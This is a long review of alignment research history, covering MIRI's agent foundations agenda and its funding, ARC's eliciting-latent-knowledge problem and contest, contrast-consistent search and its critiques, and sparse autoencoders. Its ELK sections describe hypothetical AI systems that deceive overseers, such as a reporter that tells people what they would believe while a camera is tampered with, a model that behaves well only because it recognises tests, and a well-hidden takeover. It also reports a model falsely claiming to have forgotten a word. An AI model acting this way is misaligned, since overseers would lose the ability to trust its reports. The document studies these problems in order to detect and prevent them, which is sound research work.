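Someone could accept every step of the argument and still prefer the theoretical work if she thought aligning scaled-up machine learning was nearly impossible. Christiano expected reinforcement learning to do most of the training, whereas today's language models first acquire broad abilities by predicting text. But his central forecast, that known methods would go much further than sceptics expected, has held up well.

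### The 2016 review

MIRI's largest outside test came the same year, when Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that later became Coefficient Giving, asked it for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. At the funder's request, the selection favoured newer staff. Two of four technical advisers read each of the four written papers, and eight academics helped judge how much progress the papers represented. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the group then met for a day.

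Open Philanthropy's advisers concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. Reviewers found most of the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper, on self-reference in proof-checking software, impressed its reviewer. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

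The four advisers, Christiano, Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had just co-written *Concrete Problems*, as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant. The academics had advised only on progress, so the judgement that the agenda mattered less than other work came largely from people who had chosen other work. They may still have been right, and few others were qualified to judge. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most favourable to MIRI. But the review and the rival agenda were not independent verdicts.

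MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they didn't have time to discuss the work enough. If so, their reaction was weak evidence either way. But this defence leaves outsiders with no obvious way to detect failure.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation gave logical induction a very positive review. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research might be extremely valuable, and it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. It granted MIRI about $2.7 million more in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020.

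### How MIRI itself moved

MIRI had begun to diversify before the review was finished. In July 2016, it committed about half its research time to a machine learning agenda and kept the other half for agent foundations (MIRI, *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"*, 2016).

In 2017 MIRI started a more ambitious line of research. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, described a search for new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. The researchers hoped to find methods as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Engineers would build software to test the researchers' intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and MIRI would keep the technical details private by default. Agent foundations continued in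 parallel. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon.

Two years later, in December 2020, Soares reported that this push had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was writing about the engineering-heavy programme that began in 2017, though people sometimes read his statement as an admission that agent foundations failed. MIRI went on supporting both programmes on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022. The failure is still somewhat relevant to agent foundations, since Soares had presented the new work as an attack on the same sort of problem from new angles. It is hard to say how relevant, because MIRI published so little about what it had tried.

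In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had responded better to warnings about AI in 2023 than they expected. They now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Later that year MIRI parted ways with the agent foundations team, after its leaders had considered keeping the researchers as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella. One MIRI employee said that the leaders collectively did not have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though the employee personally thought that its existence did more good than harm.

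### Three reasons for leaving

People usually explain the decline of agent foundations in one of three ways: the mathematics stalled, AI arrived by another route, or time ran short. These explanations have very different implications for whether the agenda was right.

If agent foundations research had stalled, that would be evidence against the claim that its problems were tractable, but the record is mixed. Logical induction was a real advance, and Soares wrote in 2018 that he had also solved the original version of a problem about agents that approve successors like themselves. But researchers did not find the theory of counterfactuals that decision theory needed, or a satisfactory account of corrigibility. These gaps after a decade of work by a small team with few rivals are some evidence that the problems are hard, though ten years is not long in mathematics for a question about the foundations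 of reasoning.

The success of deep learning is evidence against the view that advanced AI would require a deep theory of intelligence. It does not contradict Soares and Fallenstein, who had allowed for this outcome. To refute them, someone would have to align a system much smarter than humans without using the theory they thought necessary. Training current models to follow instructions is some evidence that this can be done, and more than existed in 2014, but their argument was about systems that could outwit their designers. Deep learning did remove the simplest way to apply the theory, which was to build an AI on it from scratch.

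Short timelines lower the value of slow research, but they are not evidence about whether the agenda's claims are true. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in nine years, which is inside the 20-year window for which Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought the work least useful. Leaving agent foundations for this reason is evidence-driven updating, but a newcomer who hears that the field "moved on" may easily infer that somebody showed the agenda to be mistaken.

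### The defenders' reply and the work that remains

Soares answered the charge of impracticality by saying that MIRI's aim was "deconfusion" and that it had never been trying to design an AI. Deconfusion means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He compared it to the progress from Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but needed hundreds of pages of notes to convey it, to James Clerk Maxwell, who put it into a few equations. On this view, logical induction is valuable as a hint about what good reasoning is, and its running time hardly matters. Another MIRI employee has since called the agent foundations team a clear success, saying that its ideas became basic to how people in AI discuss agency.

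This has some merit, since corrigibility is now a standard term among researchers who have never read a paper on the Löbian obstacle. But researchers can sincerely feel less confused when they aren't, and Soares admitted that outsiders had to judge the progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

Other defenders accepted MIRI's new strategy but still objected to the closure. They argued that if governments did agree to halt AI development, the extra time should be used, and slow foundational research would be among the work that benefited most. Another argument was that AI systems might soon speed up research, so the field should have well-posed theoretical questions ready for them. This is in tension with the original agenda, because MIRI had chosen its problems partly on the grounds that people could not safely delegate them. The two positions are partly compatible,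 since a computer can check an AI's proof of a theorem, so an untrustworthy prover does little harm. But a computer cannot check whether a formal definition of corrigibility captures what people want from a shutdown button, and correct proofs would not reveal an error in that definition.

After the closure, several former MIRI researchers sought funding through a new network called AFFINE, but they received relatively little and mostly went back to applying individually. Dovetail and a few independent researchers also continue the work.

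### The five tests applied

The field's shift to ordinary machine learning began before language models had shown how far existing methods would go. *Concrete Problems*, MIRI's own machine learning agenda and Christiano's argument all date from 2016, when agent foundations had just produced its best result. The early movers were acting on a forecast, while people who chose prosaic alignment after 2020 had much stronger evidence for the same choice. MIRI's later moves, by contrast, followed the failure of the 2017 programme and then the advances and public reaction of 2023.

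The case for evidence-driven updating is weakest on independence, because a handful of people wrote the rival problem list, made the strategic argument and advised the main funder. But Christiano's reasoning was public, so those who followed him could check it, whereas the diners in Banerjee's restaurant queue could not check each other's tips. MIRI's own departure is also hard to explain as herding. When its leaders lost hope in their research, they went into policy rather than join the majority working on neural networks, because they thought that work was unlikely to succeed either.

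The stated reasons hold up fairly well. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it would want a stronger case for the research or more impressive results, and it increased its funding within about a year, after receiving a strong review. MIRI also had a habit of committing to forecasts in advance, and Garrabrant took over forecasting progress in each research area in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). Christiano said that a strong argument that prosaic alignment is infeasible ought to change people's priorities. MIRI's leaders would say that they have supplied one, but most of the field disagrees.

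Agent foundations failed when Open Philanthropy's advisers asked whether solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from advanced AI. Prosaic alignment has not faced quite the same test. Its experiments on current models produce results that anyone can see, and some have changed how companies train their systems. That makes it more useful today than logical induction, though agent foundations never aimed at immediate usefulness. It is still unknown whether prosaic methods will work on systems smarter than the people supervising them.

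For most of this period, the researchers who stayed with agent foundations had enough money and people to argue with. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) announced that donors had passed the campaign's final target, and Open Philanthropy made the largest of its grants listed above in 2020, four years after its critical review. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agenda declined because funders abandoned it. After 2024, the selection effect looks more plausible. The remaining researchers lost their institution and found only small grants to replace it, although nobody had refuted their work. Students who wanted to join them also had far fewer places to apply than those who wanted to study neural networks.

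## Why did eliciting latent knowledge draw a crowd and then fade?

Christiano's case for prosaic alignment left open how people could supervise a machine learning system that knew more than they did. By 2021 he was running ARC, which looked for theoretical answers that would apply to ordinary neural networks. That December, ARC published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, and by March 2022 it had received 197 proposed solutions. Interest then declined. Critics found serious faults in the best-known experimental method, and ARC turned to a more basic mathematical problem.

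### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera. The AI uses a predictor, a neural network that forecasts what the camera will show after a proposed series of actions, and picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions keep thieves out, but others let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera without making the video look any worse. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap somewhere in its activations, and the problem is how to get that information out.

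More cameras would help for a while. But if the vault's security system were capable enough, it might find ways to fool all of them, and the owner would be in an arms race with it.

The obvious approach is to attach a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People know the right answers only in simple cases, so they train the reporter on those and hope it also answers honestly in hard cases.

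Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two agree whenever the person would be right, so the training data cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer. If the training data contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces them.

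### The builder and the breaker

ARC worked on the problem through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce the human simulator. The situation can be unlikely, as long as it is possible. The proposal fails unless the builder can show that the situation is implausible.

Christiano and colleagues chose this severe standard deliberately. They feared that a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave no time to find another. They also thought they could test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

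The first proposals were to improve the training data. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the cases, since the operator knows about tricks the watchers miss. The breaker replies that the reporter could imitate an extremely careful human who checks for every trick a person might think of. Such a reporter would pass the training and still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.

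AI assistants might then teach people the physics. But training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow, so assistants good enough to explain everything could cost far more than the vault's AI. ARC wanted a solution that added only a little to the cost of the unsafe system, because otherwise people would have an incentive to build the unsafe one.

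The builder could also use the same kind of training to find the model of the world that predicts best, then ask people to adopt it. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people using it could forecast the video but no longer say what had happened in the room. ARC called the task of matching the AI's concepts to human ones "ontology identification" and focused much of its research on it.

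Since better data did not settle the matter, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make training prefer the translator.

| Penalise the reporter for | Why this might favour the translator | How the breaker replies |
|---|---|---|
| Being complicated | The simulator has to contain a whole human view of the world | Translating from a large enough predictor is more complicated still |
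| Computing for a long time | The translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | Imitating a person may be quick, while a huge predictor takes long to search |
| Using results that the predictor computes late | The simulator needs the finished video | The predictor may learn what people will believe before it learns what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits one predictor, as a dictionary fits one language | The simulator can check which predictor it has and talk nonsense to the others |
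| Giving answers that do not fit together across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | A more elaborate simulator can keep its story straight |

The third reply is the least obvious. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only later decides whether to steal it. The predictor can compute early on that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but only later whether it is. A reporter rewarded for answering early would therefore learn to report what the owner will believe.

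None of this showed that ELK was impossible. ARC described its case against the consistency penalty as far from watertight. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. A counterexample in this game shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but the method may still work on every system that anyone builds.

### The contest

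In January 2022, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that the contest was mostly a way for ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, to find people to hire. Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog, explained the puzzle to its readers in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000.

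The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, or $274,000 in all (*ELK prize results*). A proposal could win by surviving the counterexamples ARC had already published. ARC then published new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

The largest group of winners wanted to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. A translator passes on facts that are missing from the video, so its answers should help the second AI more than a simulator's would. ARC replied that a simulator could pass on the same facts in code, through made-up answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

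Another winner, Sam Marks, imagined a series of thefts in which a screen goes up in front of the camera faster each time. A simulator reports every theft until the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch, then abruptly reports none. A translator's answers hardly change from one theft to the next, so one could penalise abrupt changes. But the predictor may store its knowledge in a form where a tiny change, like adding the word "not" to a sentence, reverses the meaning. In that case the honest answers would be the ones that change abruptly, and the penalty would fall on them.

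ARC admitted that it had underestimated how far the proposals would converge. Most explored approaches it had already considered, which is some evidence that two people had found most of the easy ones before the contest began. The evidence is weaker than 197 independent proposals would provide, because the entrants had read the same long report and started from its examples.

Posts on LessWrong give a rough record of what happened next. The site's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page lists 100 posts up to early May 2025, with 3 from the last weeks of 2021, 56 from 2022, 20 from 2023, 11 from 2024 and 10 from the first months of 2025. People published roughly eight a month in the first quarter of 2022, then fewer than three a month over the next seven months. The rate recovered in November and December, with 13 posts, most of them about ARC's next ideas or a new experimental method.

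Posting first dropped when the contest ended, before anyone had published an experiment that counted against ELK. The count is good evidence of that timing but poor evidence of how many people were working on the problem, because users apply the tag loosely (one tagged post is about decision theory) and the website may have cut the list off at exactly 100 posts. The figures also don't show a steady decline, since people posted faster in early 2025 than in 2024, although three of the ten posts came from a single critic of ARC's research.

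### Searching for truth in real models

The new experimental method gave people something they could run on a computer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as whether cats are mammals and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A language model reads both versions, and a linear probe turns the activations for each into a probability that the statement is true. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. It learns by minimising a penalty:

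(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the "yes" and "no" versions. The first term is zero when they sum to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01. A probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25, and one that assigns 0.9 to both statements gets 1.45. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features of a text other than its truth would behave so consistently.

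"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested an unsupervised probe on six models and ten datasets. With one model excluded because it had trained on most of the datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a careful version of simply asking the model. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. Another test put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the models. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the unsupervised probe's stayed above 80%. This looked like a small case of a model containing knowledge that its answers didn't reflect. But the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so the result rests largely on one model.

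Criticism came quickly. In early 2023 Fabien Roger found that some probes with random weights also scored well, once someone had decided which end of their scale meant "true". Scott Emmons pointed out that in Burns and colleagues' experiments, a standard statistical technique applied to the same pairs of statements was 97–98% as effective as their method. The consistency requirement seemed to contribute little to the results.

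Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) then proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the method could not single out truth even in principle. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana. It would give the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the penalty is zero even though the probe has learned only to detect mentions of bananas.

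The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training would find them, so the team ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and gave these to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50%, and many sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. That prompt encouraged the mistake, since it described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. But in a subtler version that described only her general attitude, nearly half the contrast-consistent probes still learned what she would say.

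The Alice probes are simple human simulators, because they report what somebody believes. Farquhar and colleagues expected later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addressed the problem of prominent but irrelevant features, so some researchers evidently thought the approach was worth repairing.

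Probes that learn from labelled examples did better. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project, which had started by building on contrast-consistent search, went on to produce *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). In that paper, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 models, eight on each of 12 datasets, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the arithmetic dataset, for example, the models learn to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 7 = 29 counts as true.

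The team trained probes only on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When the team trained the probes only on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, the figure was 75%. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in the same test, and only 15% when it was trained on all the examples without labels, as its inventors intended. The team also trained an anomaly detector on normal activity from Alice's easy questions. Given one of Bob's hard questions and one of Alice's, it would rate Bob's as more anomalous 95% of the time.

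These results are encouraging because they show that a model can still represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But the researchers had introduced the errors themselves and knew all the correct answers. The ELK report was about a system whose concepts people might not share, and no 2023 model could fairly test that case.

### ELK since 2025

Researchers still work on the question, though often not under its old name. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it, and then tried to recover the fact. Methods that read activations helped, but the most effective methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision and presented them as a promising approach to ELK. *MechELK* (2026)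 tested a new method on quirky models and used contrast-consistent search as one of its baselines.

The 2021 vocabulary is also still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the distinction between the translator and the simulator. It proposes training a model under supervision of varying quality, in the hope that the model will learn how to behave under an ideal supervisor.

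*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor to the original report, proves that no training strategy can guarantee an honest AI if its feedback depends only on how the AI behaves, even if all the feedback is correct. One of its examples is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. The developers can check its answers about rain but have no record of sunshine. An honest system and one that says whatever the developers would accept can earn identical rewards, so the rewards provide no basis for selecting the honest one.

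The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network, and it doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely. ARC, which posed the problem, had already argued informally in 2021 that information beyond behaviour seemed necessary, but outsiders have now turned that argument into a theorem with a proof anyone can check.

### ARC's own path

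In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a paper on the presumption of independence, a problem it described as central to its approach to ELK. ARC uses "heuristic argument" to mean one that estimates a quantity by treating events as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each has a one in a million chance. If nothing in the model's structure links them, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that chance by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ trials, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

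ARC hoped to use such arguments to avoid having to translate an AI's concepts. Normally the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the room. If researchers could explain precisely why the predictor predicts that the camera will show one, a computer could check whether the same explanation applied to a new case. It would flag a prediction with a different cause, such as a rigged camera. ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection.

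This turned out to be hard to make precise. Between 30 April and 2 May 2025, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published three posts under the heading "Obstacles in ARC's agenda", on finding explanations, anomaly detection, and estimating the probability of rare events. ARC announced the series on its website.

During 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around a narrower aim. *Competing with sampling* sets out this aim as the matching sampling principle. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behaviour by running it on random inputs. The principle holds that for any type of network, another method can do at least as well in the same computing time by reasoning from the network's structure with the help of a short explanation. ARC calls such a method mechanistic, but admits it has no formal definition of the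 word.

For example, a rough argument from a network's structure might suggest that its average output over strings of zeros and ones is 0. If someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, ordinary sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred outputs but still use 0 for the rest, giving an average very close to 0. It would change its answer only if given a structural reason for the pattern. Not extrapolating from the sample could help with a dangerous model, which might behave well on a hundred tests because it recognises tests, even though it looks absurd in a harmless case like this one.

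ARC has made progress on the narrower problem and now has an algorithm that beats sampling on simple networks with random weights. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Jacob Hilton of ARC described how the team moved to these networks after studying rare outputs. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no hidden knowledge to elicit.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (May 2026), Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), listed anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, "mostly on the back burner". He wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he doubted that anyone at ARC could explain how it would work. He also said that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it, and that continued failure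 to do so would be a huge red flag.

In mid-2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC's plan requires that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC the best single backup if they do. If the plan fails, he sees a significant chance of recognising this within 6 to 12 months.

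### Did researchers drop ELK?

The originators of eliciting latent knowledge only partly stayed with it after the crowd left. Christiano still aims for a solution that works in the worst case and still believes theory can find one, but ARC no longer works directly on the question it asked in 2021. Replying to a comment on his announcement, Christiano said that ARC's tools could estimate the chance that investigating some incident would turn up something horribly wrong, and that this estimate would jump if an AI began to take over. He excepted a takeover so well hidden that an investigation would find nothing. The swapped diamond is a similar case, and ARC has put it off until it can explain networks at all.

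Some of the people ELK attracted also stayed close to the problem. Hilton won a prize in the contest and is now ARC's vice-president of research. Vikrant Varma, another winner, was a lead author on the DeepMind critique, and Marks helped supervise the work on secret knowledge. Hoagy Cunningham, who also won a prize, later wrote one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders. ELK was their entry point to the field, which is roughly what ARC had wanted from the contest.

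The order of events fits evidence-driven updating well for contrast-consistent search, since critics had published experiments against it within months. It fits less well for the contest, where posting slowed in spring 2022, when the prize money ran out and ARC had just published counterexamples to the main families of proposals. The counterexamples gave people who read them a good reason to stop, but anyone who had come for the money also had a reason. None of the 100 post titles announces that its author is giving up, so we can't tell from the record who stopped for which reason. Wentworth's imagined newcomer, who leaves when she sees that she is getting nowhere, wouldn't show up in the record either.

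The evidence from the experimental branch is more independent than the evidence in any part of the agent foundations story. Roger, the DeepMind team and the EleutherAI team each ran their own tests and found weaknesses in contrast-consistent search, although they could read each other's work. Emmons relied on the inventors' published results rather than new data. In the theoretical branch, ARC posed the problem, judged the entries and supplied most of the counterexamples, so outsiders had to rely heavily on its judgement before the 2026 theorem.

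ARC has been unusually willing to say in advance what it expects. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 ARC would be much closer to solving ELK, or would at least understand why it was so difficult. By then ARC had a new approach, but had published neither a solution nor a proof that none exists. Christiano and his colleagues had estimated only a 25% chance of major progress within a year, and they continued the work. Christiano's current commitments are more specific. He told a commenter that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that it is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

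The field does worst on the test of equal standards. Under ARC's builder-breaker method, one imaginable failure was enough to defeat a proposal for ELK. Nobody holds linear probes to that standard, and a probe that recovers 89% of a gap would fail it immediately. People who moved from ELK to interpretability therefore moved to work that is judged more leniently. They can fairly reply that ARC's standard was too strict, since a tool that catches most lies is worth having. But that is a decision to work on a different problem, and the original one remains unsolved.

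Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* entry estimates that between one and ten people work full-time on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach. ARC had paused hiring in January 2024, but Christiano now expects it to grow quickly. He thinks the safety community undervalues this kind of work. It has received a little attention from outsiders. EleutherAI ran its own experiments on anomaly detection, and Matolcsi's critique drew more votes on LessWrong than most of the contest entries had.

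## Why did so many researchers take up sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024?

Researchers who used contrast-consistent search looked for truth in a model's activations and often found something else. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they hoped to avoid this problem by having a computer list as many of the model's concepts as it could find, then searching the list for the ones they cared about. By January 2025, the family of methods that includes SAEs was the most popular way to break a network into parts without labelled examples, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

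### More concepts than neurons

Many of a network's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to understand by studying one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition is a proposed explanation. A network can store a concept as a pattern across many neurons, or a direction in the space of possible activations. In a layer of 512 neurons, at most 512 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Patterns that overlap slightly will interfere, but this does little harm if few of the concepts occur at the same time.

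Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three concepts. Concept A is the direction (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the text might contain A at strength 3 and B at strength 4, or C alone at strength 5. When concepts rarely occur together, C alone is the better guess.

Anthropic's researchers first tried to prevent the problem by training networks in which very few neurons could be active at once. Individual neurons still responded to several things, and Bricken and colleagues use a small example to explain why. Their example is a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts that each have a different correct next word. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model can predict the correct word with certainty there, but must split its probability evenly among three words in the other contexts. The average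 loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two contexts, although it is harder to interpret. This was a good reason to leave the network unchanged and try to untangle its activations after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

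An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a longer list of feature strengths, f. It multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds constants and sets negative results to zero. The decoder stores one direction for each feature and adds these up in proportion to their strengths, giving a reconstruction, x̂. In the basic version, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

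The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature strength, and λ sets how heavily. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

For the same activations (3, 4), with λ = 1, using A at 3 and B at 4 gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of 7. Using C at 5 is also perfect and has a loss of 5, so training favours the explanation with one concept. Using C at 4.5 lowers the total loss further, to 4.75, although the reconstruction becomes (2.7, 3.6), with a squared error of 0.25. The penalty therefore makes SAEs underestimate how active their features are, a fault called shrinkage.

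An SAE's features come without labels, so researchers work out what each one means by reading the passages on which it is most active, and by raising or lowering its activation to see how the model's output changes.

### The results that started the wave

Hoagy Cunningham, one of the ELK prize-winners, led one of the two early projects. In September 2023 his team published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023). They had GPT-4 describe each feature and then use the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. SAE features scored well above the directions that older statistical methods found, although the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. The scores were often modest, and the first five features in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. In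 a separate test, the team needed to edit fewer SAE features than standard statistical components to change which name a model gave as the recipient of a snack.

In Anthropic's study, published in October, one author rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented, and the median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where one feature was active. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a nearly identical feature. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights, most of the features the SAE found, other than those for single words, made little sense to them, so the original features presumably reflected something the model had learned.

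It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When they set this feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They also found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. In one test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude falsely said that it had. When the team turned up a feature for inner conflict, Claude revealed the word and admitted that it could not forget it. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into such features, since a model trained on many stories about liars will have some representation of lying.

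Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI followed in June 2024 with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features could be active, which removed shrinkage. They also reduced the share of "dead" features, which are never active. About 65% of features were dead in Anthropic's largest dictionary, compared with 7% in OpenAI's.

At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed shrinkage differently in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, using one part of the encoder to detect which features were active and another to estimate their strength. In August 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released more than 400 SAEs in *Gemma Scope*, covering every layer of two open models and parts of a third. Training them used over 20% as much computing power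 as training GPT-3.

| Study | Language models | Features per dictionary | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million and 410 million parameters | Twice the layer's width in the main comparison | Automated interpretability scores; edits needed to change an answer |
| Bricken and colleagues | One layer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | Human and automated ratings; loss recovered |
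| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet (size not public) | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Reconstruction and sparsity; automated ratings; effects on output |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Up to 16 million | Reconstruction at a given sparsity; loss; recovery of known concepts |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Up to 7 billion parameters | About 131,000 on the largest model | Reconstruction at a given sparsity; blinded human ratings |
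| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | About 16,000 to 1 million | Reconstruction at a given sparsity |

### Why better scores need not mean safer models

Most of this work relied on two kinds of measure: how well an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, and how interpretable the features looked. The researchers knew that both were proxies. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory.

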